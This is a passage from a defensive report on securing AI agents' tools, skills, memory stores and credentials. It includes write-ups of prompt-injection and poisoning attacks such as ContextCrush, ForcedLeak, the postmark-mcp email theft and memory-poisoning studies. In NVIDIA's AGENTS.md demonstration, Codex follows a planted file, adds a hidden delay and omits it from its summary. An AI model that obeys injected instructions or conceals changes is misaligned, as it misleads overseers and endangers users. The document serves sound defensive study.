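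The tool writes the chosen set to a lockfile, with the exact version and hash of each skill and the capabilities that the firm allowed. At installation, the installer recomputes each hash and compares it with the one in the lockfile. A mismatch means that either the skill or the lockfile has changed. The check can confirm only that the skill is the one the firm chose, so it doesn't detect a skill that was malicious from the start. It also doesn't cover code that the skill downloads later, because the hash is computed from the skill's own files.

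The evaluation mostly confirms that the software runs as designed. The resolver took a median of 26.7 milliseconds on synthetic graphs of 1,000 skills, which matters because this type of problem can be extremely slow to solve in the worst case. Bhardwaj also created the lockfile twice for each of ten agent configurations, which had 3 to 50 skills, and the two files matched every time.

He also tested SkillFortify's scanner on 540 generated skills. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms, but he cautions that the benign skills contained nothing suspicious, whereas real ones routinely run programs and contact the network. He had expected tracking the flow of information inside skills to help, but it found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

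The scanner did worst on attacks through the dependencies themselves. It found four of the eight skills with names that imitated legitimate ones, and none of the eight that used dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a component under a name the victim already uses, hoping that an installer will fetch the wrong one. Spotting these requires registry data on who owns each name, and the scanner examines only local files.

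A larger obstacle is that real skills may not supply the information the solver needs. Bhardwaj reports that the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, does not require skills to declare their capabilities, and that MCP servers declare the inputs and outputs of their tools but not the access they require. SkillFortify infers capabilities from a skill's code and settings but misses commands that the skill assembles only while running.

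### A pinned server that kept changing

Pinning one component does not necessarily pin the components it depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (November 2026) describes an example that Corelight, a network security company, found in its own lab. An MCP server on an administrator's workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration, which named one fixed release. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

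The cause was a launcher called uvx, which fetches and starts Python packages in one step, much as npx does for JavaScript. The server's developers had supplied a lock file with exact versions and hashes, but uvx did not use it. It read the project's declared dependencies and chose versions afresh from the public registry each time it rebuilt the server's environment. Most launches reused an earlier build, but the coding assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and the launcher's cache held 19 builds of the same release, roughly one every two days.

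Any of those builds could have picked up a malicious update, even one that stayed on the registry for only a few hours. This could have had serious consequences, because the machine's MCP servers connected to the firewall and ten other management systems more than 1,600 times in one week. The article does not report malicious code in any of the 15 sets.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or software image build. These cases differ in risk, because a server that resolves its packages at installation changes much less often than one that may do so whenever an assistant starts. The sample was small, and Corelight chose it.

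James Lagermann, who led the work, says every administrator he has asked was using at least one server with the problem. His evidence is anecdotal and he has security products to sell, but the mechanism is easy to confirm and has caused trouble elsewhere. In August 2025, members of the Lean community (2025), who use a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, traced a fault in an MCP server to uvx automatically updating the server's dependencies. The developer had allowed version 1.12.3 or later of the MCP package, and changed this to allow only 1.12.3. Users then had to restart the server to get the fix.

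Corelight also tried freezing five servers. The team pinned each to one commit (an exact snapshot of its source code), installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly, and turned off update checks. Over two weeks, assistants started the servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the list from the first day. The trial shows that the method works in ordinary use, but not how many attacks it would prevent, because none occurred.

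### The cost of freezing

A frozen server also stops receiving fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them handled security functions. Old packages aren't necessarily vulnerable, and Help Net Security does not report how many had known flaws. But the packages will fall further behind unless someone updates the lock file.

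Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A firm that can't spend as much time on this could handle security repairs separately from routine updates. If hijacked releases are usually removed within minutes or hours, waiting a few days before accepting a routine update would avoid many of them. A repair for a flaw that attackers are already using should not wait that long.

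Someone still has to review what changed. Docker pins the MCP servers in its catalogue to exact commits. Two AI coding agents review each proposed change of pin, and people make the final decision. Docker says these agents are themselves vulnerable to prompt injection, for instance through comments in the code they read. So far, Docker has described the process but given no evidence of how many bad updates it has stopped.

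The map should record whether anyone still maintains each component. Some servers, such as the deprecated reference servers from the previous section, will get no more fixes, so pinning them to a version would preserve their flaws indefinitely. Their owner cannot simply withdraw the packages either. According to Help Net Security, npm lets an owner remove a package only if, among other conditions, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and one of these had more than 185,000. Replacing an abandoned component is therefore more important than pinning it.

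### Checking the record against what runs

Changes like those at Corelight can make a bill of materials wrong within days. A generator that read the project's source code would have listed acceptable version ranges, or the versions in a lock file that the launcher ignored. One that examined the running server would have listed the right packages, but only until the next rebuild. Bhardwaj describes a tool called MCPShield whose lockfile stores hashes of MCP server configurations. That lockfile would not have helped, because the configuration never changed. An AgBOM updated only on OWASP's triggers might not have changed either, because package changes are not among them.

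The G7 group and CISA both include a "generation context" in their minimum elements, meaning the stage in the software's life when the record was made. For an MCP server, the safest source for the record is the installed environment, and the firm can compare that environment's package list with the record at every start, as Corelight did in the freezing trial. A difference should stop the server or at least alert someone. Permissions need a separate check because an administrator can give an agent access to a new mailbox without changing any software.

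There is little published evidence on how accurately generators record agents. Hao and Tan cite a 2025 comparison of SBOM generators for projects written in Rust, but even a generator that found every package could miss a remote tool or a shared credential. Neither they nor Bhardwaj measured how completely their own bill-of-materials tools list an agent's components.

A firm can run its own small test of the generator. Engineers could build a dummy agent with known components: a package in a lock file, another that the launcher fetches at startup, a remote tool, a tool that registers only while the agent runs, and a credential on the shared platform. They would then run the generator on the agent, count the components it misses, and repeat the test after each major update to the generator or the agent framework.

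Remote servers limit all of this, because the firm cannot list or freeze the packages on a supplier's machine. It can save a hash of each tool's description and schema and check for changes whenever an agent connects. That would reveal a reworded instruction or a new input, but not new code behind the same description.

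## Which tools and extensions need protection first?

Even a small firm's map can list dozens of tools, more than anyone has time to review closely. A tool needs protection first if it lets an agent do something harmful after reading a stranger's text, or if its publisher can change it without the firm noticing.

Five properties make a tool dangerous. It can change things, such as deleting a record or paying an invoice. It can send data out. It brings in text from strangers. It runs with broad permissions. Or its publisher can alter it remotely. The invented firm's tools might compare like this, with illustrative entries:

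| Tool | Changes things | Sends data out | Brings in outsiders' text | Permissions | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email server | Yes | Yes | Yes | A whole mailbox per agent | Supplier, through updates |
| Code-repository server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every repository | Supplier, through updates |
| Payments ledger | Yes | No | No | Read and pay | The firm |
| Ticket search | No | No | Yes | Every ticket | The firm and package maintainers |
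| Translation tool | No | Yes, to its supplier | Yes, from its supplier | None of its own | Supplier, at any time |

Selecting tools by a single property still leaves a long list. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, which found that the share able to modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A firm with a similar mix that protected all of these first would start with about two-thirds of its tools. The security vendor Straiker judges 28.6% of 130,667 tools to be dangerous "on their face", mostly because they can access databases or files. That is about 37,000 tools, still far too many to review by hand.

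### Harmless tools that become dangerous together

Acharya and Gupta show how an attacker can chain tools that are harmless on their own. In their example, an agent that can both read files and send email can send a private file to anyone. The attacker still has to get instructions to the agent, and can do so through a third tool that reads outside text. These three tools supply the three parts of the "lethal trifecta" from the first section.

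*One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026) recounts an example from the security vendor Noma called ContextCrush. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor for help, and the agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library. Hidden instructions in the documentation tell the agent to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls, while the developer sees normal coding help.

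A single installation can supply all three parts. Noma analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills and found that half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data.

The combination is so common that a firm can't decide what to protect first just by finding it. Independent researchers scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents for the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), and 98 had all three parts, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). The firm also has to ask how sensitive the private data is, where the outgoing tool can send it, and whether anything checks the message on the way.

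Some attacks need only two parts: text from a stranger, and an agent that reads it and can run commands or make payments. The attacker doesn't need to get any data out. In Noma's DockerDash example, instructions hidden in the description of a software image made Docker's AI assistant run the attacker's commands on a developer's machine.

### Finding the combination and cutting it

Once someone has labelled each tool as a source or a sink, as in the email tool's record in the previous section, an analyst can search the map for these combinations. The analyst starts from one agent and follows the data lines inward to find private data and text from strangers, then outward to find anything that sends data or changes something. The analyst should treat agents that share a memory or hand work to each other as one agent, because the combination may be split between them.

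Removing any one of the three parts breaks the combination, so the firm can choose the one it would miss least. Gateway logs show how often the agent uses each. Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 tickets a month (all figures illustrative):

| Link | Tickets that need it | Cost of cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Read customers' messages | 1,000 | The agent has no job |
| Read customer records | 700 | Staff look up 700 records |
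| Email the customer on the ticket | 1,000 | Staff send every reply |
| Email anyone else | 4 | Staff send four messages |

The cheapest safeguard is to stop the agent from emailing anyone except the customer on the ticket. An attacker can still open a ticket and become that customer, so the firm should also limit the agent's database access to the records of whoever opened the ticket. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce both limits, since a prompt injection could make the model ignore a written instruction.

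For most agents, the outgoing link is probably the easiest to restrict. An agent often has to read outside text and private data to do its job, but it usually needs to send data to only a few places. An agent that researches topics on the open web is an exception, since it may not need private data at all. For the finance agent, the payments link is the one to cut, and the firm could require a person to approve any payment to a new bank account.

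Outgoing links are an easily missed way for an agent to leak data. In Noma's ForcedLeak example, an attacker put instructions in a web form that fed Salesforce's customer database. Salesforce's agent later read the entry, looked up sensitive records and leaked them through the address of an image, so the attacker didn't need an email tool. The address passed Salesforce's filter because its domain was still on the allowlist of trusted sites. Such lists therefore need regular pruning.

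Few firms seem to have checked these links. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports on thousands of agents that the vendor Arrakis Security examined at its customers. Of these agents, 70% had a connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive, and 99.4% of those had no verified data-loss protection on it. Some may have had protection that Arrakis could not verify.

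### The Postmark case

In September 2025, a developer published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. The developer had copied it from code of the same name that Postmark kept on GitHub. According to Koi, the security company that exposed the package, the first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address at giftshop.club. The agents did not detect the change because their emails still arrived.

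The Hacker News reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, so all fifteen clean versions came out within about two days. Koi, however, describes the package as having earned developers' trust. A long version history can be a poor guide to reliability, and a package's age is harder to fake. ReversingLabs' malware record, *postmark-mcp*, also flags version 1.0.18 and lists one contributor, no declared source repository and no dependent packages.

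Nobody has established how many organisations lost emails. The package was downloaded 1,643 times. Koi reached its "guestimate" of about 300 affected organisations by assuming that 20% of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It gives no evidence for the 20%, and it counts every active download as a separate organisation. Koi then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* bases the same estimate on 15,000 users, which looks like a slip, because 20% of 15,000 is 3,000, not 300.

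Postmark says it was not involved and had not published its MCP server on npm. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package, but copies already installed would have kept forwarding email until users removed them.

Several common protections would have failed here. The attack used no prompt injection, so a filter for hostile text would have found nothing. A network allowlist would probably have let the blind copies through, because the package sent mail through Postmark, which the firm would have had to allow. A person approving the agent's draft would not have seen the extra address, because the code added it afterwards.

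A firm could also have protected itself by pinning an earlier, clean version of the package, or by checking Postmark's own documentation, which did not mention the package. A rule in the mail service that blocks unapproved recipients would have stopped the copied emails no matter which program added the address.

### What OX found, and in which components

OX Security, which sells software supply-chain security, published a much larger study in November 2026. For its *Plug and Pray* report, it analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October. These were packages from npm and PyPI (the main public registry for Python), MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the results does not explain how OX decided which components to flag as suspicious, so it is hard to judge how many flags were correct.

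Among the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description), and 16% ran code during installation or import. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code during installation or import. OX also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills, apparently counting only flagged ones. A scanner that looks only for malicious code could miss many of these instructions.

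These are shares of flagged components, so they don't show how likely a firm is to install a bad one. If OX had flagged 1% of all servers, for example, then 22% of the flagged servers would be only 0.22% of the total.

Two studies of skills do report malicious skills as a share of all those examined. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, and its reviewers confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. In total, 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one critical issue, including some with serious weaknesses but no proof of malice. Hacker Noob Tips, a security website, describes a study led by Yi Liu and Zhihao Chen that began with 98,380 skills from two other marketplaces. Automated scanners flagged 4,287 of them, and behavioral tests confirmed that 157 were malicious, which is 0.16% of all the skills and under 4% of those flagged.

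One rate is about twelve times the other, perhaps because the marketplaces and methods differ. Even the lower rate matters to a firm that lets every employee install skills freely. At Snyk's rate, someone who picked 20 skills at random would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one malicious one, although people don't choose at random.

OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where buyers can't check the code. Infosecurity Magazine does not make clear whether these percentages cover all servers or only flagged ones. An identifiable owner is weak reassurance, since Koi says the developer of the fake Postmark package used his real name.

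OX found that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed, which may be its most useful figure for choosing protections. Postmark's pattern, where a clean tool later becomes malicious, would then be less common. A control that only watches for changes would accept most malicious servers as normal, so the firm has to check a server before first use and after each update.

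Marketplaces may not do that first check. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX reports finding no marketplace vetting across 15,465 public MCP servers. Some of the servers' addresses used expired domains, which a stranger could buy and use to answer agents' calls.

### Skills and instruction files

Skills are harder to monitor than MCP servers. A gateway can log calls to MCP tools, but a skill adds text to what the model reads. Help Net Security reports that Noma considers it guesswork to trace a later action to one line of that text. One advantage of skills is that they are usually static files that don't change until someone updates them.

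That advantage doesn't help people who install a skill after an attacker has changed it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by Zenity Labs, published in August 2026, on attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though that doesn't show how many people were victims. Snyk also warns of skills that fetch instructions from an outside address while running. A lockfile's hashes don't cover those instructions.

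Many coding agents also read a file of project instructions, often called AGENTS.md, in the project folder. The agent trusts this file, so any person or program that can write to it can redirect the agent. The file belongs on the map as a dependency, with a list of who and what can change it.

In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's security testers showed how a package could exploit this. They wrote a malicious library for the Go programming language and added it to a small project. The library checked for a setting that exists only where OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is running, and if it found one, it wrote a new AGENTS.md.

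The testers then asked Codex to change a greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". Codex followed the planted file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. The file also contained instructions to leave the delay out of its summary and to add a comment asking other AI systems not to mention it. This was a single staged demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

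OpenAI replied that the attack adds little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. OpenAI is right that the attacker must already be able to run code. But even with the agent's internet access turned off, as it was in the test, the harmful change could leave the isolated environment in the code that the agent submitted for review. An attacker with access to a temporary environment could therefore make a lasting change to the product under a trusted agent's name.

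NVIDIA recommends pinning packages, monitoring for unexpected file changes and protecting instruction files with endpoint security software. A simpler safeguard would be to restore AGENTS.md from an approved copy before the agent reads it. In NVIDIA's test, the planted file was not under version control, so a rule to ignore files outside version control would have blocked it.

### What protections achieve and cost

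The invented firm should protect the email server first because two agents share it, it brings in text from strangers and sends messages, and an outside supplier writes its updates. Payments come second because a mistake there costs money directly, and the code-repository server comes third. The translation tool is less dangerous, but the firm can remove it on the first day because nobody uses it.

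The email server will need more than one protection. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 published defences against a list of 23 kinds of attack on MCP systems, and none covered more than 34% of the list. They calculate that their own combined design would cover 91%. Both percentages measure how much of the list a defence is meant to address, not how many attacks it stops.

An approved list limits agents to tools that someone has reviewed. It has to be enforced outside the model, since an agent can read a deprecation warning and install the package anyway, as Glow Labs found. The list should also name exact versions rather than trusted publishers. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent framework carried code that stole credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). A list that trusted anything from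 Microsoft would have allowed both releases. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advises installing packages from an internal mirror that holds only approved versions. The main drawback is the staff time needed to review requests and to update the approved versions before they become outdated, as Corelight's frozen servers did.

Checking a package's publisher takes little time, and a few minutes with Postmark's documentation would have been enough to reject the fake package. Firms can also scan the tool descriptions supplied to the model. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports a scanner that caught all 20 poisoned descriptions planted for the test and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools. With so few real tools, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, and real attackers may write subtler text than the planted samples.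 The scanner checks only descriptions, so it would have missed the extra line in the fake Postmark package's code.

Isolation means running a tool where it can reach only the files and addresses it needs. Paulsen recommends deleting build environments after each job and blocking outbound connections to unapproved addresses, so that a malicious package has little to steal and nowhere to send it. Setting this up takes work, as does fixing tools that break. Buyers should test a supplier's isolation themselves, for example by trying to contact an outside address from inside it. In the AIRQ assessment, 83% of claimed defences had no independent verification, and isolation was among the hardest to verify.

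Narrowing an agent's permissions has almost no downside when the agent doesn't use the access it loses. If the firm confirms from the logs that the finance agent never needs to send email, it can remove that permission and still let the agent read the inbox. The tool itself also has to enforce the limit, which the flawed browser server in Glow Labs' study did not do.

Human approval is the most expensive protection if the firm applies it to everything. At 30 seconds each, checking the support agent's 1,000 monthly replies would take more than eight hours, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless messages is likely to stop reading them carefully. Checking only the four messages to other addresses would take two minutes. Approval has to come before the action. AIRQ found that 38% of the agents it scored could finish something irreversible before any monitoring was likely to respond.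 The reviewer also needs to see what the tool will send, including every recipient, rather than the agent's description of it.

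## Which data stores and credentials need protection first?

An agent reaches data stores through its tools and uses its credentials to open them. A data store can matter because it holds something worth stealing or because its contents influence what an agent does after reading them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two separate features of an agent's design. Access sensitivity is how sensitive the data is that the agent can reach, and input trust is how far the agent can trust the outside data it uses. A firm that grades its data only by confidentiality covers access sensitivity but not input trust.

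Suppose the invented firm lets its finance agent search the staff wiki, where employees keep office rules, holiday dates and suppliers' bank details. The firm's stores might then compare like this, with illustrative entries:

| Store | Worth stealing? | Which agent does it steer? | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Yes | Support agent | Staff, and customers through their profiles |
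| Old tickets | Yes, especially if customers pasted passwords into them | Support agent | Anyone who emails support |
| Document index of the wiki | Hardly | Finance agent, which can pay invoices | Every employee |
| Support agent's memory | Somewhat | Support agent, in later sessions | The agent, which may save customers' text |
| Gateway logs | Yes, since they hold prompts and replies | None, unless an agent reads them | The gateway |

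A thief would gain little from the wiki, but an attacker who changed one account number on it could make the finance agent send the next payment to the wrong account. A prompt injection filter would miss the change because the page would contain a false number and no hidden instruction. Kim and colleagues list this as a separate type of attack, malicious data injection. The firm should therefore grade each store by the most powerful action of any agent that reads it, as well as by what a thief could take, which makes the wiki about as important as the payments ledger.

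Logs are at first a target for theft, but if someone asks an agent to read them to diagnose errors, customers' messages in the logs can also steer the agent.

### Recording who can write

For each store, the map needs to record which agents read it, which agents write to it, and who or what else can write to it. People tend to forget these other writers because they may have no account on the store.

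To list everyone who can write to a store, directly or indirectly, an analyst can start with the direct writers. If any of them is an agent or a program, the analyst adds everyone who can write to anything it reads, then repeats this step for the new writers until the list stops growing.

Suppose the support agent posts a weekly summary of common problems to the wiki. Employees and the support agent write to the wiki directly. Customers can also write to it indirectly, because the support agent reads their tickets. A stranger's text could then pass from a ticket to the support agent, the wiki, the finance agent and finally the payments ledger. The support agent might leave that text out of its summary, but the route exists, and a list of wiki accounts would not show it.

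Shared folders belong on the map for the same reason. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory feature. Some agents still passed the goals on through shared files.

### How a poisoned entry travels

Suppose a customer's email claims that refund requests now go to a new address, which belongs to an attacker. The support agent saves this to memory as a useful fact. A week later, a different customer asks about a refund, the harness retrieves the saved fact, and the agent tells her to send her card details to the attacker's address. The agent then saves a summary of that conversation, so its memory holds two entries with the false address.

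The entry can also reach other agents. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a proposed defence for groups of agents, treats memory links between agents as lines on a graph, separate from the lines for messages. One agent can write an entry to its private memory, the system can later move it to a shared store, and a second agent can retrieve it, even if the two never exchanged a message. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that if several agents share one user's memory, one compromised agent can affect all the agents that serve that user.

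*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes persistence, where the agent keeps retrieving the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where it retrieves a different entry that carries the same payload. The distinction matters for cleanup because deleting the original leaves any copies in place. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent retrieved poison in ten later sessions, with only the original entry in five, only a later copy in two, and both in three. Deleting the original would have protected only five of the ten sessions.

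To find the copies, the firm needs a record of where each entry came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what this record should show, including which agent wrote the entry, which agents received it, and which later entries need repair. According to the survey, existing studies do not show how to find every affected entry or how to undo work that agents have already based on those entries.

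### Experiments on document collections

Many agents answer questions by searching a document collection and adding the best-matching passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. To poison the collection, an attacker has to plant a passage that ranks among the best matches and that the model then accepts.

Getting a planted passage retrieved can be easy. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker could simply copy the target question into the passage. Planting five passages per question achieved high success rates on several benchmarks. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) follows PoisonedRAG's set-up with collections of 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, and five passages are about 0.0002% of the smaller one. However, a separate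 reproduction found that success fell as a collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The results may differ because success depends more on how many genuine passages compete to answer the same question than on the collection's total size.

Small, specialised collections look especially exposed. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule made up 1.6% of the collection, which implies about 60 rules in total. With no defence, the system retrieved that rule for about 85% of test prompts, though this does not show how many answers the rule changed. Adding more planted rules stopped helping the attack at about 7.7% of the collection, because they already filled most of the places in the prompt for retrieved rules.

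*RAGuard* (2026) reports much lower attack success rates despite far more poison, at 10.1% when 10% of the collection was poisoned and 2.9% when 20% was. The paper attributes the unexpected drop to small samples of 33 to 190 questions. A layered defence reduced measured attack success to zero with almost no loss in retrieval quality, though with so few questions the true rate could still be a few percent. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tested two defences that work during the search, which cut attack success on one search model, Multilingual E5, from as much as 90% to 6% or less.

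A low attack success rate can hide damage caused by the defence itself. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without each defence. The defences stopped some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before. Which defence came out best also depended on how the researchers counted success. A firm choosing a defence should therefore also test it on the firm's ordinary questions.

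### Experiments on agent memory

Newer experiments suggest that outsiders can write to an agent's memory through ordinary messages, which would make memory poisoning a more practical threat than Kim and colleagues describe. They assume the attacker can already manipulate the agent's internals, and they consider such attackers less practical.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. In each case, a planted message reached the agent from a user, a tool or another agent, and the agent later received a task that the message was meant to corrupt. Without defences, the attack succeeded in 62.6% of cases, whereas the same models answered 94.4% correctly when their memory was clean. The attack succeeded least often against GPT-4o (54.7%) and most often against GPT-5 (66.9%), so a more capable model was not necessarily safer.

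The researchers used three kinds of poison. The simplest was one false record, such as a new address for a company system. In the second kind, the attacker split the falsehood across several messages that each looked harmless. The third was a dormant instruction, such as one to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address, which has no effect until someone asks for that report. These are the corruption rates, averaged across models:

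| Defence | One false record | Split across records | Dormant instruction | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Check each entry for consistency before saving it | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Favour reliable sources when retrieving | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

A check that runs when an entry is saved examines one entry at a time, so it works best when a single entry is enough to reveal the attack. Combining defences lowered accuracy on clean tasks by less than one percentage point, so this evidence clearly favours combining them. But roughly one attack in ten still worked, which is too many for an agent that can make payments.

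Planted entries from tools and other agents worked more often than those from users. When the researchers removed the planted entries from what the model read, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became clean. Cleanup therefore works well if the firm can find the planted entries.

All these rates assume that the later task is related to the poisoned content. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows how much this matters. Its attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi-K2.6. In separate tests of the whole attack, from planting to use, success on related tasks ranged from 41% to 74% when the aim was to change the model's behaviour in conversation, and from 3% to 66% when the aim was to make an agent take an action. On unrelated tasks, success never exceeded 5%. An attacker who wants a payment therefore has to plant something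 that the agent will look up when it pays.

Some earlier claims also deserve less weight. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the MINJA attack reportedly planted its text over 95% of the time and succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealised settings. Another attack works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), so a memory system that removes duplicates would defeat it.

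The choice of model may matter more than Gao and colleagues' narrow range suggests. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that poisoned memory worked on most models it tested, but that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it much better. Agents rarely examined stored text as carefully as fresh input. A firm can also have its agents save less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving eagerly helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

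### Credentials and the Salesloft Drift theft

On the map, a credential is a line from its holder to the system that accepts it. Anyone who copies the credential gets the same access without having to deceive the agent.

In August 2025, an attacker used this kind of access against customers of Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift belonged to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the investigation by the security firm Mandiant, and Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give the account of Google's investigators. Together they trace these steps:

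| Date in 2025 | What the attacker did | Link used |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | Entered Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user | GitHub access tokens |
| After that | Entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens | Not disclosed |
| 8 to 18 August | Exported data from customers' Salesforce systems | Stolen OAuth tokens |
| 9 August | Read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts | Stolen Drift Email tokens |
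| After the exports | Searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to Amazon and Snowflake cloud services | Credentials that people had left in the records |

How the attacker first got into GitHub is also unknown. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained it, and Mandiant's later summary doesn't either. The summary mentions that secrets were stolen from environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), which could explain how the attacker reached the cloud environment.

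Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of its own breach. The attacker entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. Its staff searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, saw no suspicious use of them, and replaced them all. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but some do, so its support records also contained credentials.

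The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google's investigators knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, it had counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The true number is probably between the two, because the larger figure is an estimate of exposure and the smaller one probably leaves out victims that said nothing publicly.

What each customer lost seems to have depended on which systems it had connected to Drift. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce and says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. At the software company Elastic, Drift Email exposed one email account, but Salesforce was unaffected. Salesloft at first said customers without the Salesforce connection were safe, and Google corrected this on 28 August. A firm that had mapped every credential Drift held could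 have checked all of them without waiting for the correction.

The map should also record who can revoke each credential. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each service.

### Stolen keys to AI models

Thieves also want the keys that agents use to access their models. In 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, described a growing trade in stolen keys, which it calls token jacking. AI providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and many set no limit on how much an account can use. Criminals find keys in code repositories and badly secured file shares, steal them with malware, or collect them through malicious packages. Business Standard reported that the TeamPCP group used malicious packages this way in 2026. The criminals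 then connect the keys to "transfer stations", services that resell access to AI models at a steep discount.

In cases that Unit 42 handled, attackers used exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Victims are unlikely to recover the money. Okta, which sells identity software, lists a loss of about the same size, possibly from the same case, along with a $25,000 bill for one software architect and the theft of $600,000 in AI credits. These are selected cases from companies that sell protection, so they show how large a loss can be but not how often losses happen.

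A key that can only call a model mainly exposes its owner to a large bill. A developer's account may be able to create more keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

Unit 42 recommends spending limits, but a limit that blocks further use can let a thief cause an outage. If the invented firm's three agents share one key and a thief uses up the key's limit, all three stop. Giving each agent its own key and limit would confine the outage to one agent.

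### What each protection removes from the map

Each protection should remove a specific line from the dependency map. If nobody can say which one, the firm may be paying for a protection that leaves the attacker's route open.

| Protection | Relation it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | From a credential to data and actions the agent doesn't need | Everything the agent does need |
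| Short-lived token | From a stolen copy to the system, once the token expires | Theft before then |
| Limit on network addresses | From a stolen copy used elsewhere to the system | Misuse from the approved addresses |
| Separate stores for trusted and untrusted text | From strangers' text to an agent that reads only the trusted store | Text that someone copies across |
| Write controls | From a person or agent to a store it has no need to change | Mistakes and attacks by approved writers |
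| Provenance marks | None by themselves; code can use them to block retrieval of untrusted entries | Entries with false or missing marks |

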